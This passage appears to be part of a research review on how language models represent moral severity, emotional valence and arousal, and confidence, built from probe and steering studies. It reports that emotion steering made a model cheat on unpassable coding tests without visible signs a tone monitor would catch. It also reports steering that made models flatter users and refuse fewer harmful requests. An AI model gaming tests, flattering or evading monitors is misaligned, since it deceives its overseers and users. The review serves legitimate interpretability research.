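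But the moral prompts ended in "morally", while most of the neutral ones ended in phrases like "is typically". When the researchers changed the last word of the neutral prompts to "morally", the activation rose to 0.096. When they changed the last word of the moral prompts to "typically", it fell to 0.007. These features responded mostly to the word "morally", and anyone comparing only the original prompts would have mistaken them for moral features.

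In *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) used more closely matched text to study moral foundations theory, the source of the axes in Chun's study. Later versions of the theory add a sixth foundation, liberty. The theory predicts that care, fairness and liberty, which protect individuals, form one group, and that loyalty, authority and sanctity, which bind people together, form another.

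The study covered three OLMo models from the research institute Ai2. For each of the six moral foundations, Reblitz-Richardson trained a probe to distinguish 32 moral sentences from 32 neutral ones of similar length, structure and topic. The probes were almost perfectly accurate, so comparing their directions is more informative than comparing their accuracy. In a middle layer of OLMo-2 1B, the mean cosine similarity between the six directions was 0.26, and every pair had a positive similarity. The mean for six probes of non-moral concepts (sentiment, register, grammaticality, tense, number and topic) was only 0.013.

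The foundations thus have distinct directions with something in common. The test found no sign of the two groups that the theory predicts, but it had almost no power. Six foundations can be split into two groups of three in only ten ways, so even a perfect match would have a 10% probability of arising by chance.

A simplified example shows why the common part may or may not be severity. Suppose a model has one number for care, one for fairness and a third that both share:

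| Average sentence | Hidden state |
|---|---|
| Neutral | (0, 0, 0) |
| About care | (1, 0, 0.6) |
| About fairness | (0, 1, 0.6) |

The vectors from neutral to the two moral averages have a cosine similarity of 0.36/1.36 = 0.26, the same as in OLMo-2 1B. The third number could be 0.6 in every moral sentence, in which case it only marks that a text is about morality. Or it could be 0.3 for minor wrongs and 0.9 for grave ones. If there are equally many of each, the average is still 0.6, so the vectors and the angle between them don't change.

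To tell these possibilities apart, a researcher would have to measure how far each sentence lies along the shared direction and compare that with human ratings of severity. The sentences in this study are labeled by foundation but not by severity.

The shared part could also reflect emotion, since moral sentences are often emotional. Sentiment was the only clearly emotional concept among the six non-moral ones, so the comparison couldn't reveal a direction that several emotional concepts share. Reblitz-Richardson acknowledges this gap and proposes a comparison with text that is emotional but not moral.

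The shared part forms early in training, whatever it represents. The mean cosine similarity in OLMo-2 1B was 0.06 before training and reached 0.34 at step 5,000. It then fell slowly to 0.29 by step 36,000 as the foundations became more distinct.

The directions for individual foundations also don't explain much about cases where the foundations conflict. Reblitz-Richardson trained further probes on dilemmas, such as a nurse breaking protocol to relieve a dying patient's pain. On average, the two relevant foundations accounted for about 12% of a dilemma's direction, compared with 4% for unrelated pairs. The rest may represent the conflict itself, but some of it probably reflects the dilemmas' more narrative style.

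### When all kinds of harm look the same

The choice of neutral text strongly affects how similar such directions appear. In the comparison above, every probe had its own matched neutral sentences. When Reblitz-Richardson contrasted six non-moral concepts with a single set of neutral sentences, the mean cosine similarity between their directions rose to 0.53. Each direction then included the difference from the same sentences, which made unrelated concepts look related.

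This may explain much of a more extreme result. In *Death by a Thousand Directions*, Shah, Angeline and colleagues (2025) trained probes for 55 kinds of harmful request, including racial hate, employment scams and weapons. In all but one layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a single direction accounted for at least 95% of the total squared length of the probes' directions. If the 55 directions were equally long and equally similar to each other, the cosine similarity between any two would be at least about 0.95. The kind of harm would then hardly affect a probe's direction, and a single direction could plausibly represent how harmful a request is.

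However, each probe had only 10 harmful prompts and 10 safe ones, and the safe ones were general instructions, apparently the same for every probe. All 55 probes could therefore have succeeded partly by recognising those instructions. Their mean accuracy fell from 90% on held-out data to 65% on prompts from other datasets. The highest-scoring words for both weapons and data theft included "Halifax", "Fairfield" and "spokesman", which also suggests that the probes had learned something other than harm.

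The information was also present in more than one direction. After Shah and colleagues removed each probe's direction from the hidden states, new probes still reached high accuracy. Ablating all 55 directions in five layers barely changed the model's behaviour, and the share of safe responses to 100 harmful prompts rose from 89% to 91%.

### A right angle that doesn't last

A better way to study the kind of harm is to remove what the categories have in common and test the effect of what remains. Park, Jeong and colleagues (2026) did this in *The Role of Fine-grained Harm Signals in LLM Safety*, using three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They paired each harmful request with a harmless one of similar form, such as a request for a plan to grow illegal cannabis indoors and one for a plan to grow tomatoes.

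For each of 11 categories, the researchers computed a difference-of-means vector from 100 such pairs. They also computed a general harm vector from a separate set of 100 pairs drawn from all categories. Using the ablation formula from the first section, they removed the general harm component from each category vector, leaving a residual. For example, if the general harm vector is (0, 1) and a category vector is (3, 4), the residual is (3, 0). The residual is always at right angles to the general harm vector in the layer where they computed it.

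A right angle doesn't guarantee independence, because adding the residuals for some categories made models more likely to call harmless requests harmful. Park and colleagues asked three models whether harmless requests could cause harm and added residuals at every layer while the models read those requests. The residuals for adult content and for hate, harassment and violence produced the most additional "harmful" answers in all three models. Those for child abuse, physical harm, illegal activity and privacy violations had smaller effects, and the rest had little or none. The order was similar across models (rank correlations of 0.89–0.97). Within each model, all the residuals had the same length, so length can't explain the differences.

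The residuals could also make models refuse harmless requests, but a residual that produced more "harmful" answers didn't always produce more refusals. In Qwen2.5-7B, the residual for hate, harassment and violence increased "harmful" answers by 60.6 percentage points and made the model refuse 1.0% of requests. The residual for illegal activity increased "harmful" answers by 5.1 points but led the model to refuse 7.1% of requests.

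A third experiment suggests how a direction at right angles to general harm can change harm judgments. Park and colleagues added a category's residual at one layer and measured the hidden state's cosine similarity with general harm in later layers. For most categories, the similarity increased more than when they added random directions that were also at right angles to general harm. The effect grew with the length of the added residual, which reached 60% of the hidden state's length.

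The toy model from the first section can reproduce this. The kept banknote has the hidden state (2, 1), where the first number represents the kind of wrong and the second its severity. Suppose the next layer adds half of the first number to the second, because wrongs against property were usually more serious in the training text. This turns (2, 1) into (2, 2). If a researcher first pushes the state towards "property" by adding (2, 0), which is at right angles to severity, the state is (4, 1) before that layer and (4, 3) after it, so the severity ends at 3 instead of 2.

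Computing something like this would be useful in a real model, since the kind of act is evidence of how harmful it is. Another possible explanation is that the residuals still contain some general harm, since the estimate of general harm comes from only 100 pairs and may be incomplete. The results held up on 100 new harmless requests, but that doesn't test the accuracy of the original vector.

Removing information about the kind of wrong from a severity vector at one layer isn't enough to keep the two apart. Researchers would also have to measure the kind of wrong in later layers and in the model's answers after changing severity, and measure severity in the same places after changing the kind.

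### One severity scale or several?

The kind of wrong can be read separately from the verdict, but it can still influence the verdict. Its relation to severity is much less clear because none of these studies deliberately varied how bad an act was within a single kind. In the comparison of harm categories, for example, child abuse differs from tailored financial advice in both kind and severity. Most people would presumably also consider child abuse worse than adult content, yet the child abuse residual had a smaller effect on harm judgments. Models may still represent severity, since subtracting general harm may have removed it from the residuals, and giving all the residuals the same length would hide any severity that their lengths carried.

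A better design would use the four wrongs from the first section. One vector would run from keeping the banknote to emptying the savings, and another from insulting the colleague to breaking the colleague's arm. Each would be averaged over many more acts of the same type to cancel out their other differences. If the two vectors pointed the same way, and adding either one made the model judge both kinds of wrong as worse, severity would be at least partly independent of kind. If each vector changed only the judgments of its own kind of wrong, the model might have a separate severity scale for each, and no single adjustment would make it harsher or more lenient about everything.

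## Is emotional intensity separate from positive and negative feeling?

It is unclear whether a vector from mild to severe for one kind of wrong also works for another. Researchers have already tried the equivalent with adjectives, since "pretty" and "gorgeous" differ in intensity much as "bad" and "horrible" do. Emotions are a closer comparison, because psychologists rate how pleasant a feeling is (valence) separately from how excited it is (arousal). None of this work measures moral severity, but it includes the clearest sign so far that intensity can change inside a model without changing how positive or negative the feeling is.

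### From "pretty" to "gorgeous"

Garí Soler and Apidianaki (2020), in *BERT Knows Punta Cana is not just beautiful, it's gorgeous*, looked for an intensity direction in BERT, an early language model from Google. They collected sentences that would suit any adjective on a given scale, inserted each adjective in turn, and recorded the adjective's hidden state. Subtracting the hidden state for "pretty" from the one for "gorgeous" should remove the meaning the two words share and leave the difference in intensity. They averaged such differences over ten sentences per scale, and then over all the scales in a dataset. They then ranked new adjectives by cosine similarity with the resulting vector, treating the most similar as the most intense.

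The vector worked on scales that were not used to build it. On two of the three test sets, the best versions ordered 74% and 93% of adjective pairs correctly, compared with 61% and 75% for a rule that treats rarer words as more intense. On the third set, which contains many ties that the method can't predict, the best version scored 65% and the rule 58%.

A vector made from a single pair of words, "awesome" minus "good", also scored about 65% on the third set, where the adjectives that appear in sentiment dictionaries are almost evenly split between positive and negative. If that vector had only pointed towards "more positive", it would have ranked the negative scales backwards, with "bad" above "horrible", and its overall accuracy should have been around 50%. BERT therefore seems to represent something closer to intensity, whether the word is positive or negative. Separate scores for positive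 and negative scales would show this more directly, and a bent line from negative to positive could still produce the same result.

Lin, Altshuler and Pierrehumbert (2024), in *Probing Large Language Models for Scalar Adjective Lexical Semantics and Scalar Diversity*, applied the method to RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT. The method worked better when they gave the model all the adjectives on a scale at once, as in "good great wonderful awesome". In the smaller RoBERTa, accuracy rose from 65% to 75% on one set and from 82% to 93% on another. They couldn't inspect GPT-4's hidden states, so they tested it with phrases such as "good but not awesome", and GPT-4 ordered 67–85% of pairs correctly.

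*Continuous Interpretive Steering for Scalar Diversity* (Cho, 2026) tested steering on a different kind of strength, how readily a weak word implies that a stronger one doesn't apply. "Some" usually implies "not all", but "warm" rarely implies "not hot". Cho pushed the hidden states of sentences from four models equally far towards the "not the stronger word" reading. That reading became much more common, but the differences between word pairs disappeared, and their new order barely correlated with the old one (−0.02 to 0.05). When Cho matched each pair's push to its grade, the correlation was 0.27–0.39, although the grades themselves supplied some of that order. A severity vector could have the same drawback and make even minor wrongs look grave.

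### Two axes for emotion

In *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) looked for valence and arousal in Llama-3.1-8B and two Qwen3 models. They used a large collection of texts that people had labelled with 27 emotions or as neutral. For each emotion, they subtracted the average hidden state of the neutral texts from the average for texts with that emotion, which gave 27 vectors. They also asked the model to rate each emotion word from −1 to 1, once for valence and once for arousal.

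They then ran a principal component analysis on the 27 vectors and used regression to find the mix of components that best predicted each set of ratings. This gave one axis for valence and one for arousal. Finally, they adjusted the axes to be at right angles, so the angle between them is not a finding.

In Llama, the first component alone correlated with valence at 0.89. No single component correlated with arousal above 0.54, but combining several raised the correlation to 0.87. Sun and colleagues calculated that figure on the same 27 emotions they used to fit the combined axis, so it is weak evidence of how well the axis would work on new cases.

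A harder test used 44,728 English words that people had rated for valence and arousal. The words' positions on the valence axis had a correlation of 0.71 with the human valence ratings, which accounts for about half the variation. For arousal, the correlation was only 0.23, or about 5% of the variation. Sun and colleagues suggest that arousal depends on the situation, which a single word doesn't specify. "Running" could describe a jog in the park or an escape from a dog.

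Steering gave better evidence. Sun and colleagues added the axes to Llama's hidden states while it continued neutral stories and answered factual questions, 130 prompts in all. A separate model trained on human ratings then scored the text from 1 to 5:

| Steering towards | Change in valence | Change in arousal |
|---|---|---|
| Pleasant | +0.75 | +0.49 |
| Unpleasant | −0.73 | +0.22 |
| Excited | negligible | +0.50 |
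| Calm | negligible | −0.16 |

Arousal can change on its own, but when valence changes, arousal changes too. This is likely because, as Sun and colleagues point out, people rate both very pleasant and very unpleasant language as more arousing than neutral language. Text the model writes about a lottery win or a house fire will get a higher arousal score than text about a bus timetable. A story can become more exciting without becoming happier or sadder, though, for example if passengers have to run for a bus that is about to leave.

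The fourth test requires selective control in both directions, so this result meets half of it. The other half may be missing for reasons outside the model, since even a vector that perfectly captured valence would raise the arousal score if there are few calm ways to describe ecstasy. The moral equivalent would be a severity vector that doesn't change verdicts and a verdict vector that makes a neutral act seem more serious whether it pushes toward approval or condemnation.

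The size of these changes may partly reflect broken text. The valence figures, and apparently the arousal ones too, come from the strongest steering that Sun and colleagues tried. On other prompts, that setting produced abnormal text in 29–71% of cases for arousal and 84–94% for negative valence. At less than half that strength, fewer than 2% of cases were abnormal, so scores from that range would be more informative.

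### A second quantity or a bend?

A single curve would also explain why steering valence raises arousal. On the bent line from the five-judgment example, moving away from neutral in either direction raises the second coordinate. *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (Choi and Weber, 2026) reports that emotions are arranged in roughly this shape.

Choi and Weber had Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B name the emotion in Reddit comments, then trained a classifier for each pair of emotions on the models' hidden states. The more easily a classifier told two emotions apart, the greater the distance they assigned to that pair. A two-dimensional map of these distances looked like a V, with neutral at the point, positive emotions along one arm and negative emotions along the other. The map for Llama-3-70B was similar.

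The researchers tested for a bend by comparing two ways of measuring distance: straight across, and along a path from neighbour to neighbour. In a one-dimensional map, path distances preserved the emotions' neighbourhoods better than straight-line distances did, by 0.16 in Gemma and 0.13 in Mistral on a scale from 0 to 1. With two or more dimensions, the two measures hardly differed. A gentle curve in a plane would produce this pattern, since a two-dimensional map has room for the bend. Human ratings of emotion words form a similar curve, so the models may have learned it from how people write about emotions.

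Choi and Weber also found variation in many other dimensions, but this doesn't rule out a single curve. Gemma's classifiers were over 90% accurate on average in every layer, which makes most of the distances nearly equal. Twenty points that are all equally far apart need 19 dimensions, whatever they represent.

The better argument against a single curve is that equally pleasant or unpleasant emotions can differ in arousal, which would be impossible if arousal were only the curve's bend. For example, anger is more arousing than sadness, and excitement is more arousing than relief. In Sun and colleagues' map these emotions are in different places, and the 27 emotions form a rough circle, as in a well-known psychological model. Earlier in the year, *Are Emotions Arranged in a Circle?* (2026) reported that no study had managed to build such a circle in a standard language model, and used a special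 training objective to create one.

The emotions form only a loose circle, since even at the best layer their distance from its centre varied by about 25% of the average in Llama and 36% in Qwen3-14B. Sun and colleagues don't compare the circle with a V, and they fitted the axes to ratings of emotion words, which encourages a layout like the human one. Both maps could be right, because Choi and Weber's shows the largest differences between emotions, while Sun and colleagues also searched the smaller components for arousal. *How Emotion Shapes the Behavior of LLMs and Agents* (2026), another steering study, warns that valence and arousal aren't strictly independent even in psychological theory, which makes their effects hard to separate.

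Arousal steering can help answer this question because it started from neutral text. If arousal and valence form a V with neutral text at its point, raising arousal should also make the text pleasant or unpleasant. Average valence hardly changed, which seems to favour arousal being separate from valence. However, the changes would also cancel out in the average if half the stories became joyful and half became frightening. Plotting each text's valence would show whether this happened.

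The push towards calm gives a less ambiguous result. If arousal depended only on valence, in a V shape, it would already be at its lowest at the point of the V and couldn't fall further, but it fell by 0.16. The change is small, and broken text might explain some of it. The evidence still leans towards arousal being partly separate from valence, with a curved relationship linking the two at the extremes.

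Choi and Weber also ran a steering experiment, between anger and joy in Llama-3-70B. They asked the model for a single sentence and had three people rate the results for valence and coherence from 1 to 10. Steering towards joy gave positive sentences (7.9) that were mostly coherent (8.7). Steering towards anger gave very negative sentences (1.1) that barely made sense (2.5), and about 40% of the recognisable words were expletives.

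The paper suggests two explanations for why pushes towards joy and anger did unequal damage. The one that fits better is that safety training has weakened the model's representation of negative emotion. The other is that a straight push moves the hidden state off the curve and into a region the model has never encountered. But the two pushes run along the same line in opposite directions, so if the curve were symmetrical, they should have done about equal damage.

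They also tried to follow the curve by adding one vector towards neutral and another from neutral to the target, but the angry sentences were no more coherent (2.4). But adding two vectors at the same layer is the same as adding their sum, so the hidden state may never have followed the curve.

### Emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5

The most detailed study is Anthropic's *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026). The researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotions. They averaged the model's hidden states over each story from the 50th token on, when the emotion should be clear. An emotion's vector is its average minus the average for all emotions. They then removed from these vectors the directions along which hidden states varied most in emotionally neutral transcripts.

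The first principal component of these vectors accounted for 26% of the variance and correlated with human valence ratings at 0.81. The second accounted for 15% and correlated with arousal at 0.66. Both correlations are based on the 45 emotions that also appeared in an earlier study of people. Valence stayed on the first component, but in some layers arousal was spread over the second and third. Sofroniew and colleagues don't find this geometry surprising and expect much simpler language models to show something similar.

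The vectors respond to the degree of an emotion as well as its kind. In one test, a user wrote that they felt really great after taking Tylenol, a painkiller, and asked for help getting more. Only the dose changed between versions of the message, from a safe 1,000 mg to a life-threatening 8,000 mg. In late layers, the "terrified" vector was much more active for the higher dose, so it evidently tracked how dangerous the situation was and not the user's cheerful description of it.

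Sofroniew and colleagues also tested whether emotion vectors influence preferences. They asked the model to choose between pairs of activities from a list of 64 and calculated Elo ratings from its choices. Being trusted with something important scored 2465, formatting data scored 1374, and helping to defraud elderly people of their savings scored 583. Adding the "blissful" vector while the model read an activity raised its rating by 212 points on average, and adding "hostile" lowered it by 303. This is mainly evidence about whether the model judges for or against something. Bliss and hostility differ in both valence and arousal, so the experiment doesn't show what arousal does alone.

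The results for harshness and flattery are more relevant to how strongly a model judges. Sofroniew and colleagues used conversations where a user made an implausible claim or pushed back against a correct answer. Adding "happy", "loving" or "calm" made the model more likely to agree when it shouldn't, and subtracting them made it harsher. Adding "angry", "afraid" or "desperate" also made it harsher, but had mixed effects on flattery.

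One user, for instance, believed that their paintings predicted the future. Without steering, the model politely disagreed. When the researchers subtracted "loving", it gave the same verdict more forcefully. When they added "loving", it called the paintings a "profound gift", which changed the verdict too. Subtracting "calm" produced swearing, capital letters and an order to see a psychiatrist immediately. The model still rejected the claim but now treated the belief as an emergency, so this vector changed severity or response strength as well as wording. A single example can't show how often each of these effects occurs, but this one shows that the same emotion vector can change the verdict or only how forcefully it is expressed, depending on whether the vector is added or subtracted.

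A model's behaviour can also change without a matching change in the emotional force of its text. In another experiment, the model had to write code that passed tests no honest solution could satisfy. Going from strong steering against "desperate" to strong steering towards it raised the rate of cheating from about 5% to 70%. In the transcript Sofroniew and colleagues print, the model cheats with no visible sign of desperation. Steering against "calm" also led to cheating, but with outbursts such as "WAIT. WAIT WAIT WAIT." A monitor that checked only the tone of the text would have caught only the second case.

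### Valence replicates better than arousal

Researchers have since repeated the geometric part of Anthropic's study twice in open models. *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* followed the published method as closely as possible on Gemma 2 27B, before any training as an assistant. van der Ben, Baur and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Models Find Happiness?*, studied two smaller models and varied which model wrote the stories. These are the correlations with human ratings:

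| Model | Valence | Arousal |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.81 | 0.66 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.72 | 0.67 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 0.83 | 0.41 |
| Apertus-8B | 0.76 | 0.45 |

The last two rows show each model's highest correlation in any layer, using stories written by Gemma-4-E4B. With stories written by Apertus-8B, the arousal correlations never exceeded 0.21 in either model. van der Ben and colleagues suspect that Gemma's stories vary more in intensity.

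The study doesn't count Gemma 2 27B's arousal correlation of 0.67 as a successful replication, because it appeared only in late layers and only with all 171 emotions. Valence was stable throughout. Arousal was also the weaker match in the vision-language models mentioned earlier.

Arousal also takes longer to form than valence. In Gemma 2 27B's embeddings, which represent each token before the model processes any context, valence correlated with human ratings at 0.48 and arousal at only 0.18. This supports Sun and colleagues' explanation for their weak result with single words. Severity probably depends on context at least as much as arousal does, because "took the money" could refer to either the banknote or the pensioner's savings.

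Neither replication included steering, so the evidence that arousal can change without valence still comes mainly from Sun and colleagues, whose table covers only Llama-3.1-8B.

### Is arousal anything like severity?

Arousal as these studies measure it is closer to how forcefully a text is written than to how serious a wrong it describes, because a police report can describe a grave wrong calmly and an excited text can describe a trivial one. The intensity of an emotion doesn't match severity either, since remorse over a terrible act can be calmer than irritation about a parking space.

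The effect of arousal on refusals also suggests that arousal is different from severity. Llama's refusal rate for harmful requests fell from 86.5% to 59.5% when Sun and colleagues raised arousal, and rose to 93.5% when they lowered it by the same amount. If arousal worked like severity, raising it should have made the model take harmful requests more seriously and refuse more of them. Higher arousal also made the model agree more often with the user's political opinions.

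Sun and colleagues think arousal affects refusals through individual words. "Can't" and "sorry" lie towards the calm and unpleasant end of their map, so raising arousal makes them less likely, and a model that doesn't begin with "I can't" tends to help. To test this, they froze the model's scores for 21 such words after the first step of each answer. Refusals fell to 26% without steering, so the words matter. But with mild steering towards calm, the rate was still 44%, which suggests that arousal also affects refusals in some other way.

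Some methods seem to change almost nothing but wording. In *Controllable Affective Generation via Latent Vector Steering*, Yong, Chang and colleagues (2026) steered three models towards eight emotions with adjustable strength. In Qwen2.5-7B, the average score for emotional intensity rose from 69.5 to 72.5, 76.2 and 84.2 out of 100 as the steering grew stronger, while the meaning of the responses stayed largely the same. They steered the models by adding vectors at the final layer, after nearly all the processing for the next word was done. Steering there can change how the model phrases a judgment, but it happens too late to change the evaluation behind that word, so this method couldn't pass the fifth test.

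It is also unclear what Yong and colleagues' vectors represent. They first computed how the hidden state shifts from a neutral response to an emotional one. According to their formulas, they then subtracted each emotion's average shift, which is the part one would expect to carry the emotion.

The main reason not to dismiss the comparison with severity entirely is the Tylenol example, in which an emotion vector tracked how serious the situation was even though the wording was cheerful. But that vector represented one emotion rather than the arousal axis, and the danger was an overdose, which isn't a moral wrong. Emotion steering can also change the punishment a model recommends, but a harsher punishment doesn't show whether the model judges the act to be worse.

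A direct comparison would vary severity and wording separately:

| | Flat wording | Heated wording |
|---|---|---|
| Mild wrong | He found a banknote and kept it. | He just KEPT it! Can you believe that? |
| Grave wrong | He moved her savings into his own account. | He took everything she had! Everything! |

If the arousal axis represents expressed force, the sentences on the right should score higher, whichever wrong they describe. If it represents severity, the sentences in the bottom row should score higher, however they are worded. A researcher could then steer along the axis while the model rates the two flat sentences from 0 to 10 and explains its ratings. If the explanations became more heated but the ratings stayed the same, the axis would control tone, and the researcher would have to find a severity vector elsewhere.

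## Is how sure a model sounds separate from what it knows?

Confidence is a second parallel to severity. Someone can be sure that an act was wrong without finding it grave, so research on confidence is only indirect evidence about severity. The advantage of studying confidence is that many questions have known answers. Researchers can ask a model the same question many times, count how often it is right, and test whether the model represents that rate separately from the confidence it states.

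### Separate directions for accuracy and stated confidence

Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, ran this test on three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They used three prompts. The first asked the model only to solve a problem. The second asked it to rate, from 0 to 100, its confidence that it could solve the problem, but not to solve it. The third asked for the rating and then the solution.

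They trained one probe with the answer-only prompt to predict how often the model got each question right in repeated attempts, and another with the rating-only prompt to predict the confidence it stated. On new questions, the probes for Qwen2.5-7B reached an R² of 0.55 for accuracy and 0.85 for stated confidence. The hidden state therefore contains information about the model's chance of success even when the prompt doesn't ask about confidence. But the two probes' directions had a cosine similarity below 0.04 in every layer, so the model seems to represent this information separately from the confidence it states.

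The angle alone is weak evidence, since two random directions are usually close to a right angle too, and the two probes came from different prompts. A stronger check used ten directions for each property, computed from the same hidden states. Removing the ten accuracy directions left the probe for stated confidence with 96–99% of its R², and removing the ten confidence directions left the accuracy probe with 72–96%. Removing a property's own ten directions reduced its R² to about zero, so, as with Jiang's repeated deletions, a second copy of the information is unlikely to explain the result.

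Steering then changed the stated confidence over a wide range. These are the average ratings on MATH, a set of competition problems:

| Model | Strongest push down | No steering | Strongest push up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 23.1% | 64.7% | 99.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 18.2% | 45.3% | 85.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 29.3% | 66.0% | 92.5% |

Vectors computed from MATH also worked on general knowledge questions, though in Qwen2.5-7B they moved the average on one such set only from 58% to 69%.

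It is less clear what the vectors represent. Miao and Ungar built them by asking for a rating of the same question under different instructions. One instruction told the model that it was extremely uncertain about its mathematical abilities and should rate most problems below 20. The question's difficulty can't explain the vector, because the question stayed the same, but the vector may partly encode the instruction to write a low number. It would then act like the number habit of model C, which judged the banknote a 2 and wrote 4. A severity vector built from "be strict" and "be lenient" prompts would have the same weakness. The strongest pushes were also large interventions, at 75% of the length of the average hidden state.

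Miao and Ungar put the two directions to practical use. They used a probe to estimate how likely the model was to solve each problem, then steered its stated confidence towards that estimate. In Mistral-7B, the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy fell from 35.1 to 3.3 percentage points. However, the model solved the problems in a separate run without steering, so the steering could not have affected its accuracy.

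### When the model answers and rates in one go

The separation looked different when the model rated its confidence and solved the problem in the same answer. For this comparison, Miao and Ungar used difference-of-means vectors instead of probes, one running from low to high stated confidence and the other from low to high accuracy. When the model only rated its confidence, the vectors' cosine similarity rose to +0.26 in one layer. When it did both, the vectors pointed in opposing directions, and the similarity fell as low as −0.63. Steering the stated confidence in this setting also lowered accuracy, which fell further the more the rating moved.

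Miao and Ungar call this the "reasoning contamination effect". They suggest that signs of effort on a hard problem get mistaken for engagement, which raises the model's confidence when it is struggling. But the prompt asks for the rating first, and they read the hidden state at the end of the prompt, before the model has written any reasoning. The reversal already appears there, so it can't come from the written solution, though it might come from preparing to solve the problem.

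A reversed angle also doesn't have to mean that the model stores the two properties differently. Suppose a hidden state has one number for accuracy and another for stated confidence, each either 0 or 1. The model is confident about 150 questions but gets 50 right, and is unconfident about another 150 but gets 100 right. The accuracy number then averages 1/3 for the confident questions and 2/3 for the others, so the confidence vector is (−1/3, 1). By the same calculation, the accuracy vector is (1, −1/3). Their cosine similarity is (−2/3)/(10/9) = −0.6, although the two numbers are separate and a probe could read either one perfectly.

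In this example, the angle reverses because the model is confident about the questions it gets wrong. Adding the confidence vector would also lower the accuracy number. If later layers relied on that number, the answers would get worse, as they did in the experiment. Training probes on the combined prompt would show whether the two properties can still be read along separate directions.

A vector that has no side effects with one prompt may have them with another. A researcher might compute a severity vector while a model only rates wrongs from 0 to 10, then use it while the model gives a verdict, reasons and a penalty in one answer. Tests on the ratings alone can't show whether the vector would change the verdict.

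### How strong is the evidence for a medical claim?

Confidence concerns the model's own answer. The strength of medical evidence is a closer match to severity, because it is a property of the claim being judged and varies in degree separately from the verdict. A claim can be true but poorly supported, or well supported and later overturned. Tayebi Arasteh (2026), in *The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations*, tested whether 22 open models represent the strength of evidence.

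The study used 20,611 medical claims, each with its evidence graded high, moderate, low or very low. The grades came from three frameworks. Two were sets of US public health recommendations. The third was Trialstreamer, a database of clinical trials, and Tayebi Arasteh graded its claims by how well each trial guarded against bias. A probe then predicted each claim's grade from the model's hidden state at the end of the claim.

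The measure of success was AUROC. For a single grade, this is the probability that the probe's score for that grade is higher on a random claim with the grade than on a random claim without it. A score of 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. The median over the 22 models, averaged across the four grades, was 71.8. Larger models did no better, and the smallest model had the best score, 75.7.

When Tayebi Arasteh asked the models to state the grade, their median accuracy was 22%, slightly below the 25% expected from guessing. The probes got 47% right. But 48.5% of the test claims were graded "low", so always answering "low" would have beaten the probes, and the accuracy gap is a poor measure of what the models failed to express. Rank correlations are a fairer comparison. The probe's score had a median correlation of 0.34 with the true grade, compared with −0.03 for the stated grade, or 0.08 when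 the prompt included examples.

The labels may also explain part of the failure. About 96% of the graded claims came from Trialstreamer, where the grade depends on how a trial's risk of bias ranks against that of other trials. A one-sentence finding rarely shows that ranking, so the models may have had little information about the grade to express.

### A signal that word counts read better

The probes' success depended mostly on vocabulary. A simple classifier that counted words and short character strings reached an AUROC of 78.9, higher than the probe on any of the 22 models. Adding the hidden states to this classifier lowered its AUROC by an average of 5.6 points. After Tayebi Arasteh accounted for the word-based score, the probe's correlation with the grade fell to 0.11 and was not significant in any model.

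The signal also failed to transfer. Probes trained on two grading frameworks and tested on the third scored 52.0, about chance. On medical topics left out of training, the median score was 58.0, but individual topics ranged from 38.7 for excessive alcohol use to 100 for cardiovascular disease. The highest scores were on topics whose claims came from a single source, so the probe could score well by detecting the source.

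A severity probe could fail in exactly this way. "Murder" and "assault" appear in descriptions of grave wrongs, and "littering" in descriptions of minor ones, so a probe might predict human ratings from such words alone. It should at least outperform a word-count classifier on the same descriptions. A harder test would use pairs like these:

- He stole her pen and borrowed her car.
- He stole her car and borrowed her pen.

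Both sentences describe a theft and contain the same words, so counting single words can't tell them apart. A model that represents severity should still place the second further along the severity direction.

The researcher should also train the probe on one severity dataset and test it on another with different raters and a different style. If the probe fails that test, the model may still have a general representation of severity. In *The Confidence Manifold*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained probes to tell correct from incorrect answers in 11 models. They use "confidence" to mean the model's internal representation of correctness, not the confidence it states. Probes trained on one dataset scored between 39 and 66 on others, but training on several datasets together raised the scores to 73–91 in instruction-tuned models with at least 1 billion parameters. A severity probe may also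 need training on several datasets before the researcher can tell whether severity has a general direction.

### Distinct from truth, but no lever

Tayebi Arasteh also tested whether the grade simply tracked truth. That would matter for moral judgment too, since truth overlaps with valence on the axis that Lu and colleagues found. In the full collection, the direction for grade predicted whether a claim was true with an AUROC of 84.2, but strong grades often occurred with particular truth labels there. On a smaller set where grade and truth were unrelated, the same kind of direction predicted truth at chance (50.4), and the directions for grade and truth were at right angles.

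Balancing the labels shows why the first result was misleading. On the balanced set, a probe read the grade almost perfectly, with its AUROC rising from 71.8 to 99.9. Such a jump suggests that the probe was recognising the source of each claim. The claims with high grades came from public health findings and overturned medical practices, while most of those with low grades came from a collection of trial results written to a template. A direction for writing style would also be at right angles to the direction for truth, so the evidence for separate representations is weaker than it looks.

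Steering gave no sign that the models use the grade direction. Tayebi Arasteh added this direction to the hidden states of six models and measured how certain they said they were. It had a larger effect than random directions in only three of the six, and the average difference was not significant. Measuring the stated grade would have been a more direct test, because a model could in principle grade the evidence higher without sounding more certain.

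### Unsure about the facts

Uncertainty can also come from ambiguity in the question. In *Improving Confidence Estimation in Language Models with Linear Representations of Ambiguity*, Nikas, Subramani and Mueller (2026) looked for directions that represent ambiguity. They paired ambiguous sentences with rewrites that had only one meaning, and computed a difference-of-means vector for each of four types of ambiguity. Because the two sentences in a pair are otherwise similar, topic is less likely to explain these directions than those in the clinical study.

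Adding such a vector made models more likely to call a sentence ambiguous, and the effect was larger for sentences that really were ambiguous. Nikas and colleagues describe this selective effect as weak. In one example, a model had found nothing ambiguous in a question about when the current Dalai Lama was born. With the vector added, it wrote that the phrase could be slightly ambiguous because several people have held the title.

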